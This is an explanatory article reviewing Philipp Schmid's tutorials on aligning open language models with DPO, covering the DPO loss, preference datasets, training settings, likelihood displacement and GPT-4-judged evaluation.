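# Philipp Schmid's tutorials on aligning open language models with DPO

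## Schmid's case for DPO over PPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. Philipp Schmid, a machine learning engineer, wrote two step-by-step guides to using DPO on open models, whose weights anyone can download: *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face* (2024) and *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO* (2025). Both include full code for a single graphics processor (GPU) and use TRL, a training library from the AI company Hugging Face. The model trains on a public preference dataset in the 2024 guide and on its own answers to maths problems in the 2025 guide.

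Schmid was a technical lead at Hugging Face, where he managed its partnerships with the big cloud providers and, as he described it, built language models "using RLHF for enterprise and business use cases". He joined Google DeepMind in 2025 and was a staff engineer there in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Philipp Schmid*, a conference biography. He compared DPO with PPO most fully in a talk to the MLOps Community, a group for people who run machine learning systems, rather than in either guide. The group posted the talk in February 2024 as *From Research to Production*. He said in the talk that the first guide had come out the same week. The guide is dated January 23, but it mentions a leaderboard update of February 2, so it more likely came out in late February.

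### How RLHF works with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The classic version has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. OpenAI had about 13,000 training prompts for this step, and contractors wrote the answers.

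The next step is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a human judge would. It is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking is split into pairs, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. This training relies on an assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

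Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, so the model being trained can drift toward strange answers that happen to score well. To limit this, the training subtracts a penalty from the score when the model moves away from the SFT model.

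All this has to sit in memory at once. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, count at least four models:

- the policy, which is the model in training
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting state, for measuring drift
- the reward model
- the critic, which estimates the reward to come and so gives PPO a baseline for judging each answer

They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters would need 220 GB of GPU memory at a batch size of one, on cards that hold 80 GB each. They did not run that version because of its "extreme cost". LoRA, which trains small added matrices on top of a frozen model, reduced the figure to 68 GB. Each sample still took 18.75 seconds, with 17.23 spent running the models and 1.52 updating weights.

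### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same goal as PPO. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and beta sets the price of moving. PPO climbs towards the maximum by trial and error. But the problem also has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

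$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert explains why this policy is optimal in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF. Dividing the goal by minus beta turns it into the KL divergence between the policy and the right-hand side of this formula, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

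Nobody can use the formula as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around instead and solved for the reward. Write $\Delta^*(y)$ for the shift in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the best policy. Then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\Delta^*(y)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

Here the Bradley-Terry assumption pays off. It uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\Delta$ for the shift from the reference model to the policy in training, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

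$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the score replaced by beta times the policy's shift in log-probability from the reference model. Training is therefore a classification problem over a fixed list of pairs. The model doesn't generate any text during training, and DPO doesn't need a critic either. It still needs the reference model, but one can compute that model's log-probabilities once in advance and store them. Lambert estimates in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that this halves peak memory.

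One pair of answers can illustrate the arithmetic, with beta set to 0.1 as in both of Schmid's guides. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so values around minus 100 are ordinary.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training (same as reference) | −120 | −115 |
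| Log-probability after some training | −118 | −125 |
| Change | +2 | −10 |
| Change times beta | +0.2 | −1.0 |

The reward margin is the difference between the two entries in the bottom row, 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2. Before training, the margin was zero and the loss was −log σ(0) = 0.693. Now the loss is −log σ(1.2) = 0.263. The policy's implied probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer has risen from 50% to 77%.

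The loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities have changed from the reference, so the rejected answer's higher starting probability does not matter. It also does not matter which answer accounts for the change. Most of this margin comes from the rejected answer becoming less likely, and the loss would be just as low if the chosen answer had also become less likely, provided the rejected one had dropped by 12 more than the chosen one. Lambert counts this among DPO's weaknesses.

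The example also shows how beta works. DPO weights each pair's gradient by how wrong the model still is about that pair. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.23 at a margin of 1.2. With a beta of 0.5, the same movement would give a margin of 6 and a factor of about 0.002. The pair would then have almost no further effect on the weights, and the policy would stop close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

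### What Schmid claims, and where

The 2024 guide does not mention PPO. It compares DPO with SFT, and Schmid warns that DPO needs preference data and an additional reference model, and so more memory and compute than SFT.

In his talk, Schmid argued that PPO needs an additional reward model, more data and a complex infrastructure with several models in memory, and that only a few labs can run it in a "very robust and stable way". DPO trains directly on the comparisons, which removes a step from the pipeline and makes training cheaper because there is no extra model to train. As evidence that preference training helps, he showed two charts, from Anthropic and the InstructGPT paper. He said both companies used PPO, so the charts support DPO only if it works about as well as PPO. As evidence for DPO itself, he cited Zephyr, a Hugging Face model, and his own guide, in which a judge preferred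 the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's.

By 2025, Schmid was making four claims for DPO over PPO: that it is simpler to implement and debug, converges more reliably, needs less compute and fewer hyperparameters, and "achieves comparable results". He ran no PPO baseline for either guide, and he cites the DPO paper as his source for the method.

Of Schmid's claims for DPO, its simplicity is the easiest to accept. The loss takes four lines of code, and Lambert writes in his textbook that the lower barrier to entry is the most important thing about DPO and its relatives. DPO removes the reward model from the training loop, but someone or something still has to judge the answers. For tasks where no rule can check correctness, Schmid recommends in his 2025 guide using an 8-billion-parameter reward model or a language model as judge.

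The DPO paper bases its claim that DPO needs less compute on the method's design. Its main experiments measure rewards and win rates, not memory or hours. DPO does save compute, but how much depends on the comparison. Schmid trains adapters (LoRA's small added matrices) and uses the original model underneath them as the reference model, so he doesn't need a second copy. Santacroce and colleagues did the same with PPO and also shared one base model among all four roles, which cut the memory for the models themselves from 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB. With LoRA, PPO needed less memory than ordinary SFT of the full model. DPO's more durable advantage is probably time, because it doesn't generate answers during training.

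The claim that DPO is more stable than PPO also has decent support. Rafailov and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that PPO's updates can be very noisy without a good critic, and that a good critic is hard to train. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward models at 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO models trained on questions from the StackExchange forums often learned to repeat themselves, and several attempts to fix this in standard PPO did not work. But DPO was also difficult at first. According to Lambert's lecture, people did not find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023, and his textbook singles out surprisingly low learning rates. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic concern, which is that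 DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, so a mislabelled pair can change the model a lot.

The DPO paper's evidence on performance is more limited than its reputation suggests. Rafailov and colleagues ran three tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews, with an automatic classifier's score as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at every amount of drift, even when PPO was trained directly on the true reward. This result is the clearest of the three, but it comes from the easiest task.

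The second task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, where PPO did best. Temperature sets how random the output is, and PPO got much worse at high temperatures while DPO did not. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly six points on a sample of 272. GPT-4 preferred DPO's in the same comparison 54% of the time when told to judge concision as well as content, and 47% when not told to consider concision. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

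The dialogue test has no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned base model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO matched this stand-in or did slightly better.

The original experiments therefore consist of one toy task, one real task with a modest lead, and one comparison by proxy. ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL*, a sympathetic explainer, calls them "not very convincing" because of their small scale, and puts more weight on later models such as the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, whose developers reported that DPO was stable at that size. But Tülu 2 shows that DPO improves on SFT, not whether it keeps up with PPO. Schmid's "comparable" is at least more careful than the paper's abstract, which says DPO beats PPO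 on sentiment and matches or improves on it elsewhere. It is a fair summary of the 2023 evidence, but by January 2025 it needed a caveat because several head-to-head studies had found DPO slightly worse.

### Two meanings of "aligning"

Schmid does not think everyone needs preference training. In the talk he estimated that fine-tuning alone might be enough for 80 to 90% of use cases. He gave no data for the figure, and it is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb for building something with SFT first, collecting user feedback, and only then considering preference training.

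He also distinguished two meanings of aligning a model. For products such as ChatGPT, he said, it mostly means preventing harmful output, and this training leads to replies that begin "as a language model I cannot". It can also mean making answers more like the ones people want. His example was a programming question with two correct replies, one in plain text and the other with a code snippet and a link to the documentation. As a developer he would always pick the second, and preference training can push a model towards it.

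Schmid told the audience that he believes generative AI can be used responsibly only through open source. He gave no argument for this, and when he returned to open models later in the talk, he showed them catching up with closed ones in quality. Asked later about safety testing, he said preventing harmful content is very important for public-facing applications, while the situation inside a company may be different. He suggested Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags harmful inputs and outputs, and said human experts would still have to do the red teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to make a model misbehave.

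The tutorials pursue only the second kind of alignment. In the 2024 guide, Schmid uses GPT-4 to judge which of two models gives better answers, and in the 2025 guide he uses a benchmark to measure how many maths problems a model solves correctly. He did not test whether DPO made the model more or less likely to produce harmful output in either guide.

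## The 2024 recipe: a public preference dataset and a GPT-4 judge

In his first guide, Schmid takes a chat model that has already been through SFT and trains it on 11,000 preference pairs, which takes about an hour and a half. He then has GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers from before and after this training.

### The starting model

The model is dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Cognitive Computations' model card, *Dolphin 2.1*, describes it as "uncensored". The developer filtered the training data "to remove alignment and bias". It warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests and advises users to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service.

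The filtering applied only to the fine-tuning examples, so it could not undo what Mistral's model had already learned. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion thread about a neighbouring version, a user posted the model's refusal to explain how to make crystal meth. Someone replied that "uncensored" only means the instruction data contains no refusals.

### How GPT-4 labelled the pairs

The preference data comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pool includes several sizes of the same model families, so that a given writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

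DPO needs pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, which have to be derived from the scores. Zephyr's developers used a separate overall score that GPT-4 gave each answer along with a written critique. Argilla, a data annotation company, found hundreds of answers with the top score of 10 but a highly negative critique, and traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. It switched to the mean of the four ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs.

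Schmid uses a later, "cleaned" version. According to the notes in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, it leaves out prompts that also appear in the TruthfulQA benchmark, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the lower-rated ones. Some pairs therefore contrast a good answer with a terrible one, while in others the two are nearly equal in quality.

The relabelling made little difference to benchmark scores. Argilla trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench against Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.4% against 90.6% on AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as judge. Either DPO works well even with many doubtful labels, or these benchmarks are not sensitive enough to show the difference.

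Many labels are still doubtful. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored UltraFeedback and several similar datasets with an independent reward model. Its scores matched the chosen-rejected order in only 70 to 80% of pairs. *Helpful or Safe?* reports similar agreement, 73.0% and 74.6%, for two general reward models on 500 UltraFeedback pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, which is worse than chance.

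These labels therefore favour helpfulness over safety where the two conflict, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include any safety conversations. Schmid's run does not provide the alignment layer that Dolphin's developer recommends.

DPO on UltraFeedback still helps. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, it raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 51.4 for a Llama model and from 56.6 to 58.4 for a Qwen model. DPO on TuluDPO, a larger mixture, raised the two averages to 54.0 and 59.6.

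Schmid treats UltraFeedback as a stand-in for what he considers the best dataset, one that represents the real preferences of one's own users or customers. He also lists public datasets, human labelling and mixtures of methods. For people with no preference data yet, he suggests having models of different quality answer their SFT prompts. The Orca DPO dataset does this, with GPT-4's answers as chosen and Llama 70B Chat's as rejected. This is cheap because nobody has to judge the answers. But the label then depends on which model wrote the answer, so a model can lower its loss by picking up GPT-4's style. UltraFeedback's mixed pool of models was meant to prevent this shortcut.

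### Preparing the text

Schmid shuffles the dataset and keeps 13,750 pairs, 11,000 for training and 2,750 for testing. He doesn't set a random seed, so anyone who repeats the run will get different pairs.

Each example becomes a triple of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. The prompt contains the whole conversation before the last turn, with a default system message ("You are Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant.") if the conversation has none. The chosen and rejected conversations may differ only in the last turn, because DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. All three parts use ChatML, which shows who is speaking with special markers. Dolphin was trained on this format during SFT.

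The prompt can be up to 1,024 tokens long, and the prompt and answer together up to 1,512. Schmid truncates longer examples from the beginning to keep the answer intact. He writes that he would rather filter out long examples than truncate them, but he left the filtering lines commented out, so the code truncates them if run unchanged.

### Training on one GPU

Schmid uses QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen model in 4-bit numbers.

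| Setting | Schmid's choice | What it saves or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Frozen, 4-bit | Needs about 4 GB for the weights instead of 14.5 GB at 16 bits, with some loss of precision |
| Adapter | Rank 256, on all linear layers | Gives about 670 million trainable weights, 9% of the model. This leaves plenty of room to learn, but costs memory and makes overfitting easier |
| Reference model | The base model without the adapter | Avoids a second copy in memory, but still needs a second pass over each pair |
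| Beta | 0.1 | Holds the model loosely, at the bottom of his usual range of 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 5e-5 | Learns quickly, but may move too far from the reference model |
| Length | One epoch, batches of 12 | Takes about 917 steps and shows the model each pair once |

Training took about 90 minutes on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Schmid estimates that the batch size would have to drop to 1 on a 24 GB card.

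Schmid cites a rule from Hugging Face's *Alignment Handbook* that DPO needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than SFT. He then cuts his SFT rate of 2e-4 to 5e-5 and calls this "40x smaller", but it is only 4 times smaller. The rule would give a rate between 2e-6 and 2e-5, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the current documentation, suggests about 1e-5 for adapters. Schmid's model did improve at 5e-5, but the learning rate is the first setting to lower if a model gets worse.

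Two smaller details matter to anyone who copies the code. Schmid evaluates on the test pairs every 700 steps, so his 917-step run includes only one evaluation. That isn't enough to show the usual sign of overfitting, when the margin keeps growing on the training pairs but levels off on the test pairs. Also, the adapter learns on top of 4-bit weights, but Schmid's test code loads the base model in 16 bits, so the model he tests differs slightly from the one he trained.

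### Reading the training logs

Schmid tells readers to watch for a falling loss and a growing reward margin. If the margin stalls, he suggests raising beta or adjusting the learning rate.

Raising beta can make the logged rewards and margins misleading, because TRL multiplies them by beta before logging them. The table below shows the earlier example and two variations.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Beta | Logged margin | Loss |
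|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −120 → −118 | −115 → −125 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Same model, higher beta | −120 → −118 | −115 → −125 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.002 |
| Both answers less likely | −120 → −130 | −115 → −137 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

With beta at 0.5, the same model has a margin five times as large and a loss close to zero. A higher beta also multiplies the gradient, but this does little to help a stalled run because Schmid's optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the effect. The higher beta still holds the model closer to the reference model, so the model moves less even though the curve looks better.

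Dividing the reward margin by beta makes runs with different betas comparable. Hugging Face's trainer also logs the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward, and changing beta alone does not affect that number.

### When both answers become less likely

In the last row of the table, the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely, yet the margin and the loss are the same as in the first row. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves while the chosen answers become less likely on average. This is common, and according to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than chosen ones more likely.

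Probabilities add up to one, so some other answers must become more likely. This displacement is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. They argue that training pushes the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction can point to something unrelated or opposite.

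They also tested this on UltraFeedback. They ranked pairs by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs. The more similar the two answers in each pair were, the more probability the chosen answers lost. In the least similar group, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect, so a reader can't find the risky pairs by comparing the text.

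In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to make it refuse harmful requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in favour of another very similar one.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a more general reason for displacement. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a goal that penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset. The best policy for that goal makes both the chosen and the rejected answer at most 37% as likely as before, provided some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward. This condition almost always holds, because a dataset usually contains only two of the practically endless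 possible answers to each prompt.

How much this matters for a chat model like Schmid's is unclear. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, that its exact impact is not well known. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many chat models. It is more likely to harm maths, because few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make maths and reasoning worse. But in tests by Djuhera and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback raised scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 76.2% to 78.5% for Llama and from 71.3% to 74.9% for Qwen.

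Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Removing similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% least similar pairs in their safety experiment, and refusal rates went up instead of down.
- **Adding an SFT term,** which rewards the model directly for keeping the chosen answer likely. This also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stopped chosen answers from losing probability, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.
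- **Changing the loss.** Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which in effect raises beta for an answer as its probability drops. It performs about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

The SFT term is the easiest to try because TRL can now add it with one setting. There is less reason to look for a better loss. In a 2026 study by Li, cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

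It helps to track the log-probability of the chosen answers, as well as the margin, when running Schmid's recipe. If that log-probability falls steadily, other answers are becoming more likely, but the logs don't show which ones. Finding out requires reading the model's outputs.

### Testing the model

Schmid recommends a "vibe-check", which means reading a few answers to new prompts. His prompts include questions about the length of fence around a garden and about getting rid of llamas in the backyard.

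His code for this check has a bug. It stores the chat-formatted prompt in a variable called `messages` but then passes the raw question to the model. The input therefore lacks the turn markers used throughout training, and odd answers may come from the missing format rather than from DPO. The fix is to pass `messages` instead, built with `add_generation_prompt=True` so that the text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The line that prints the answer also needs changing, because it removes only as many characters as the raw question contains.

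The main test is MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The original Dolphin and the DPO version answered all of them, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers for each turn, which makes 160 comparisons. DPO won 45, lost 17 and tied 98. Schmid's headline figure, a win rate of 0.5875, counts each tie as half a win:

$$\frac{45+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 98}{160}=\frac{94}{160}=0.5875$$

The ties pull this figure towards 50%. Without them, DPO won 45 of 62 comparisons, or 73%. But ties were the most common result, at 61%. FastChat, the software Schmid used, shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counts a win only if the same model wins both times. A tie can therefore mean that the judge rated the answers equal or that its verdict changed with the order. For most questions, DPO made no difference that GPT-4 could reliably detect.

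The second turn of each question continues the conversation from the first, so the two turns are not independent. Treating all 160 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54 to 63% for the win rate. If the second turn added no information, the interval would be about 52 to 65%. By this judge's standards, the improvement is probably real but small. The result comes from a single training run, so neither interval includes variation between runs.

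### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

GPT-4 chose the answers that the model trained on, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the result. The win rate therefore shows that the model learned some of the preferences of GPT-4 models. Schmid concludes that its answers are closer to what "humans/AI would prefer", but he tested only AI preferences.

To support using a model as a judge, Schmid cites the MT-Bench developers' finding that strong models agree with people 80% of the time. Cui and colleagues found less agreement, with GPT-4 matching individual human judges 59.7% of the time and the majority of three judges 68.6% of the time. Their comparison allowed ties, so chance agreement was only 33%. The human judges agreed with each other slightly less often than with GPT-4.

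Good average agreement can hide large errors on individual sets of prompts. Cui and colleagues compared their own model with others on three sets. GPT-4 gave it an average win rate of 67.3%, and human judges gave it 64.3%. But on one set GPT-4 gave it 61.0% and humans 46.3%, and on another GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and humans 68.1%. Claude 3 Sonnet, another company's model, gave it an average of 76.1%, further from the human figure than GPT-4's.

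Cui and colleagues warn that an answer's length, position and style can bias model judges. FastChat addresses position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but nothing in Schmid's test corrects for length. AlpacaEval 2 reports a separate win rate that does. DPO can also encourage longer answers, so Hugging Face offers a version of the loss that divides by length.

Schmid doesn't report how long the answers were. According to his notes, generating them took about 60 minutes for the original model and 120 for the DPO version. The DPO version could have taken longer because its answers were longer, or because he had not merged the adapter into the model, which slows generation. Counting the tokens in the two saved answer files would show whether its answers were longer.

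Schmid calls the result a good start and suggests human evaluation, more epochs and a larger dataset. Human evaluation would fill the biggest gap. More training is a less obvious choice, since Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which more training examples made displacement worse. Improving the data may be safer than adding more. Djuhera and colleagues combined five datasets, kept only pairs where their reward model agreed with the original ranking, and also filtered by prompt quality and type of task. The filtered dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and produced higher average scores on all eight models they tested.

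## The 2025 recipe: training on the model's own maths answers

In his second guide, Schmid replaces the public dataset with answers from the model he is about to train. The task is maths, so a short script can check the answers and nobody has to judge them.

The model comes from another of Schmid's guides, *How to fine-tune open LLMs in 2025 with Hugging Face*. There he trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with one epoch of SFT on 10,000 examples from Orca-Math, a set of 200,000 word problems with solutions. He used Spectrum, which estimates how informative each layer is and trains only the top ones, in this case 30%. He calls the task a made-up example because open models can already solve such problems.

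### Building pairs from four attempts

Schmid takes 5,000 problems from DMath, a collection of 10,000 grade-school word problems. The model writes four solutions to each, and a regex (a text-matching pattern) checks whether each answer is correct. Correct solutions become chosen answers and incorrect ones rejected answers. The script skips problems where all four solutions are correct or all four are wrong, which leaves about 1,900 pairs.

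If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that four independent attempts include both a correct and an incorrect solution is

$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4$$

More attempts raise this chance. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used a similar method with 30 attempts per problem.

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a mixed set, 4 attempts | Chance of a mixed set, 30 attempts |
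|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | nearly 100% |
| 70% or 30% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 90% or 10% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% or 1% | 4% | 26% |

With four attempts, the problems that drop out are mostly those the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The training therefore makes the model more reliable on problems it already solves some of the time, but doesn't directly help with problems it never solves.

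If the script keeps one pair per problem, 38% of the problems had some solutions marked right and others marked wrong. That is low for a model that solves a little over half of the questions in a similar benchmark. With a 55% chance of solving each problem, it would produce a mix on about 87% of them. Either most DMath problems are very easy or very hard for this model, or the regex often gives all four solutions the same wrong mark. Reading a few dozen of the skipped problems would show which.

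Schmid calls the regex "very simple and naive". It can miss a correct answer because the model wrote 1,000 instead of 1000, or pick up the wrong number because the solution ends by checking its result. Some pairs then contain two correct solutions, and the model learns about formatting instead of maths. Schmid suggests making the model end with a fixed line, "The Answer is: [ANSWER]", or adding a language model as a judge. Even a perfect regex checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

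For tasks that no rule can check, Schmid suggests the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, which at the time ranked in the top 10 of the RewardBench benchmark for reward models. It scores the answers before training starts, so it doesn't take up memory during training. Scores are finer than right or wrong, so one has to decide which answers to pair. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on training research agents, describes one way. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst. Dropping pairs with equal scores left about 21,000 pairs.

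### Why the model's own answers might work better

Schmid describes his method as offline DPO with on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. He argues that pairs of these answers reflect what the model can currently do. A pair from UltraFeedback may lower the probability of an answer the model would almost never have written, which changes little in practice. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two sources on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Every model tested tended to give its own answers a higher probability than the dataset's. Using one model for both answers also prevents training from relying on style differences between two models, as it can with the Orca DPO pairs.

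The data are fully on-policy only until the first update, because the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. By the third epoch, the model may be training on mistakes it no longer makes, while any new mistakes are missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents a batch generated in advance as a compromise, because online methods often need feedback from a person or a reward model throughout training. Schmid checks answers with a regex, which takes almost no compute, so a fixed batch mainly saves him the time needed to generate new answers.

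### Evidence for on-policy pairs

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, tested whether it matters which model wrote the answers. When EuroLLM-9B trained on pairs of its own answers, DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The researchers then took the answers from another model, aya-3B, and kept everything else the same. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points, and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains depend on which model wrote the answers, not on how good the answers are. The aya-3B answers were good enough to train aya-3B itself, with DPO ahead in 11 of 14 settings, but they may have been too weak for a model three times the size.

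*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems and full-scale language models. Methods generally did better if they sampled new answers during training or lowered the probability of bad ones. DPO lowers the probability of bad answers but doesn't sample new answers during training, even when the starting model wrote the pairs. The study therefore supports repeated sampling more than it supports Schmid's single batch.

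Tajwar and colleagues also found that sampling helps most when the starting model is unlikely to produce the best answers. When those answers are already likely, supervised training can work well. Schmid keeps only problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, so his chosen answers were already fairly likely, and SFT on the correct solutions might have done just as well.

Pang and colleagues made that comparison with Llama-2-70B-chat, using about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K and testing on the benchmark's separate test set.

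| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO on pairs of the model's own solutions | 61.8% |
| SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO with an added SFT term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, two rounds | 78.0% |
| The same, three rounds | 81.1% |
| The same, four rounds | 81.6% |

Plain DPO, the version in Schmid's guide, did slightly worse than SFT. The largest single gain, 11.3 points, came from adding the SFT term. During training, the chosen solutions became less likely without this term and more likely with it. The researchers also included the human-written solution among the correct ones, so the pairs were not purely on-policy.

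In each later round, the updated model wrote new solutions, and the researchers built new pairs from them. This fresh data helped more than adding pairs within a single round, as two rounds gave 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs gave 74.8%. The gains shrank with each round, perhaps because the problems stayed the same.

The added SFT term does not always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the term made a similar multi-round method worse, and attributes this to a collapse in the model's output distribution. The same study casts some doubt on using only on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 83.9% on GSM8K with a mixture of sampling sources and 83.1% with on-policy sampling alone. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the scores were 51.2% and 49.5%. Both gaps are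 small.

Maths pairs have another weakness, whoever writes them. A rejected solution may contain several correct steps before the mistake, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole text. Identical opening words cancel out in the loss, but sampled solutions usually diverge early, so DPO penalises the correct steps after that point. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, that avoids this by comparing single next steps after a shared correct beginning. Schmid's regex can't produce such pairs because it doesn't find where a solution goes wrong.

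### The training settings

| Setting | 2024 guide | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 11,000 | about 1,900 |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 |
| Adapter rank | 256 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 5e-5 | 5e-6 |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.1 |
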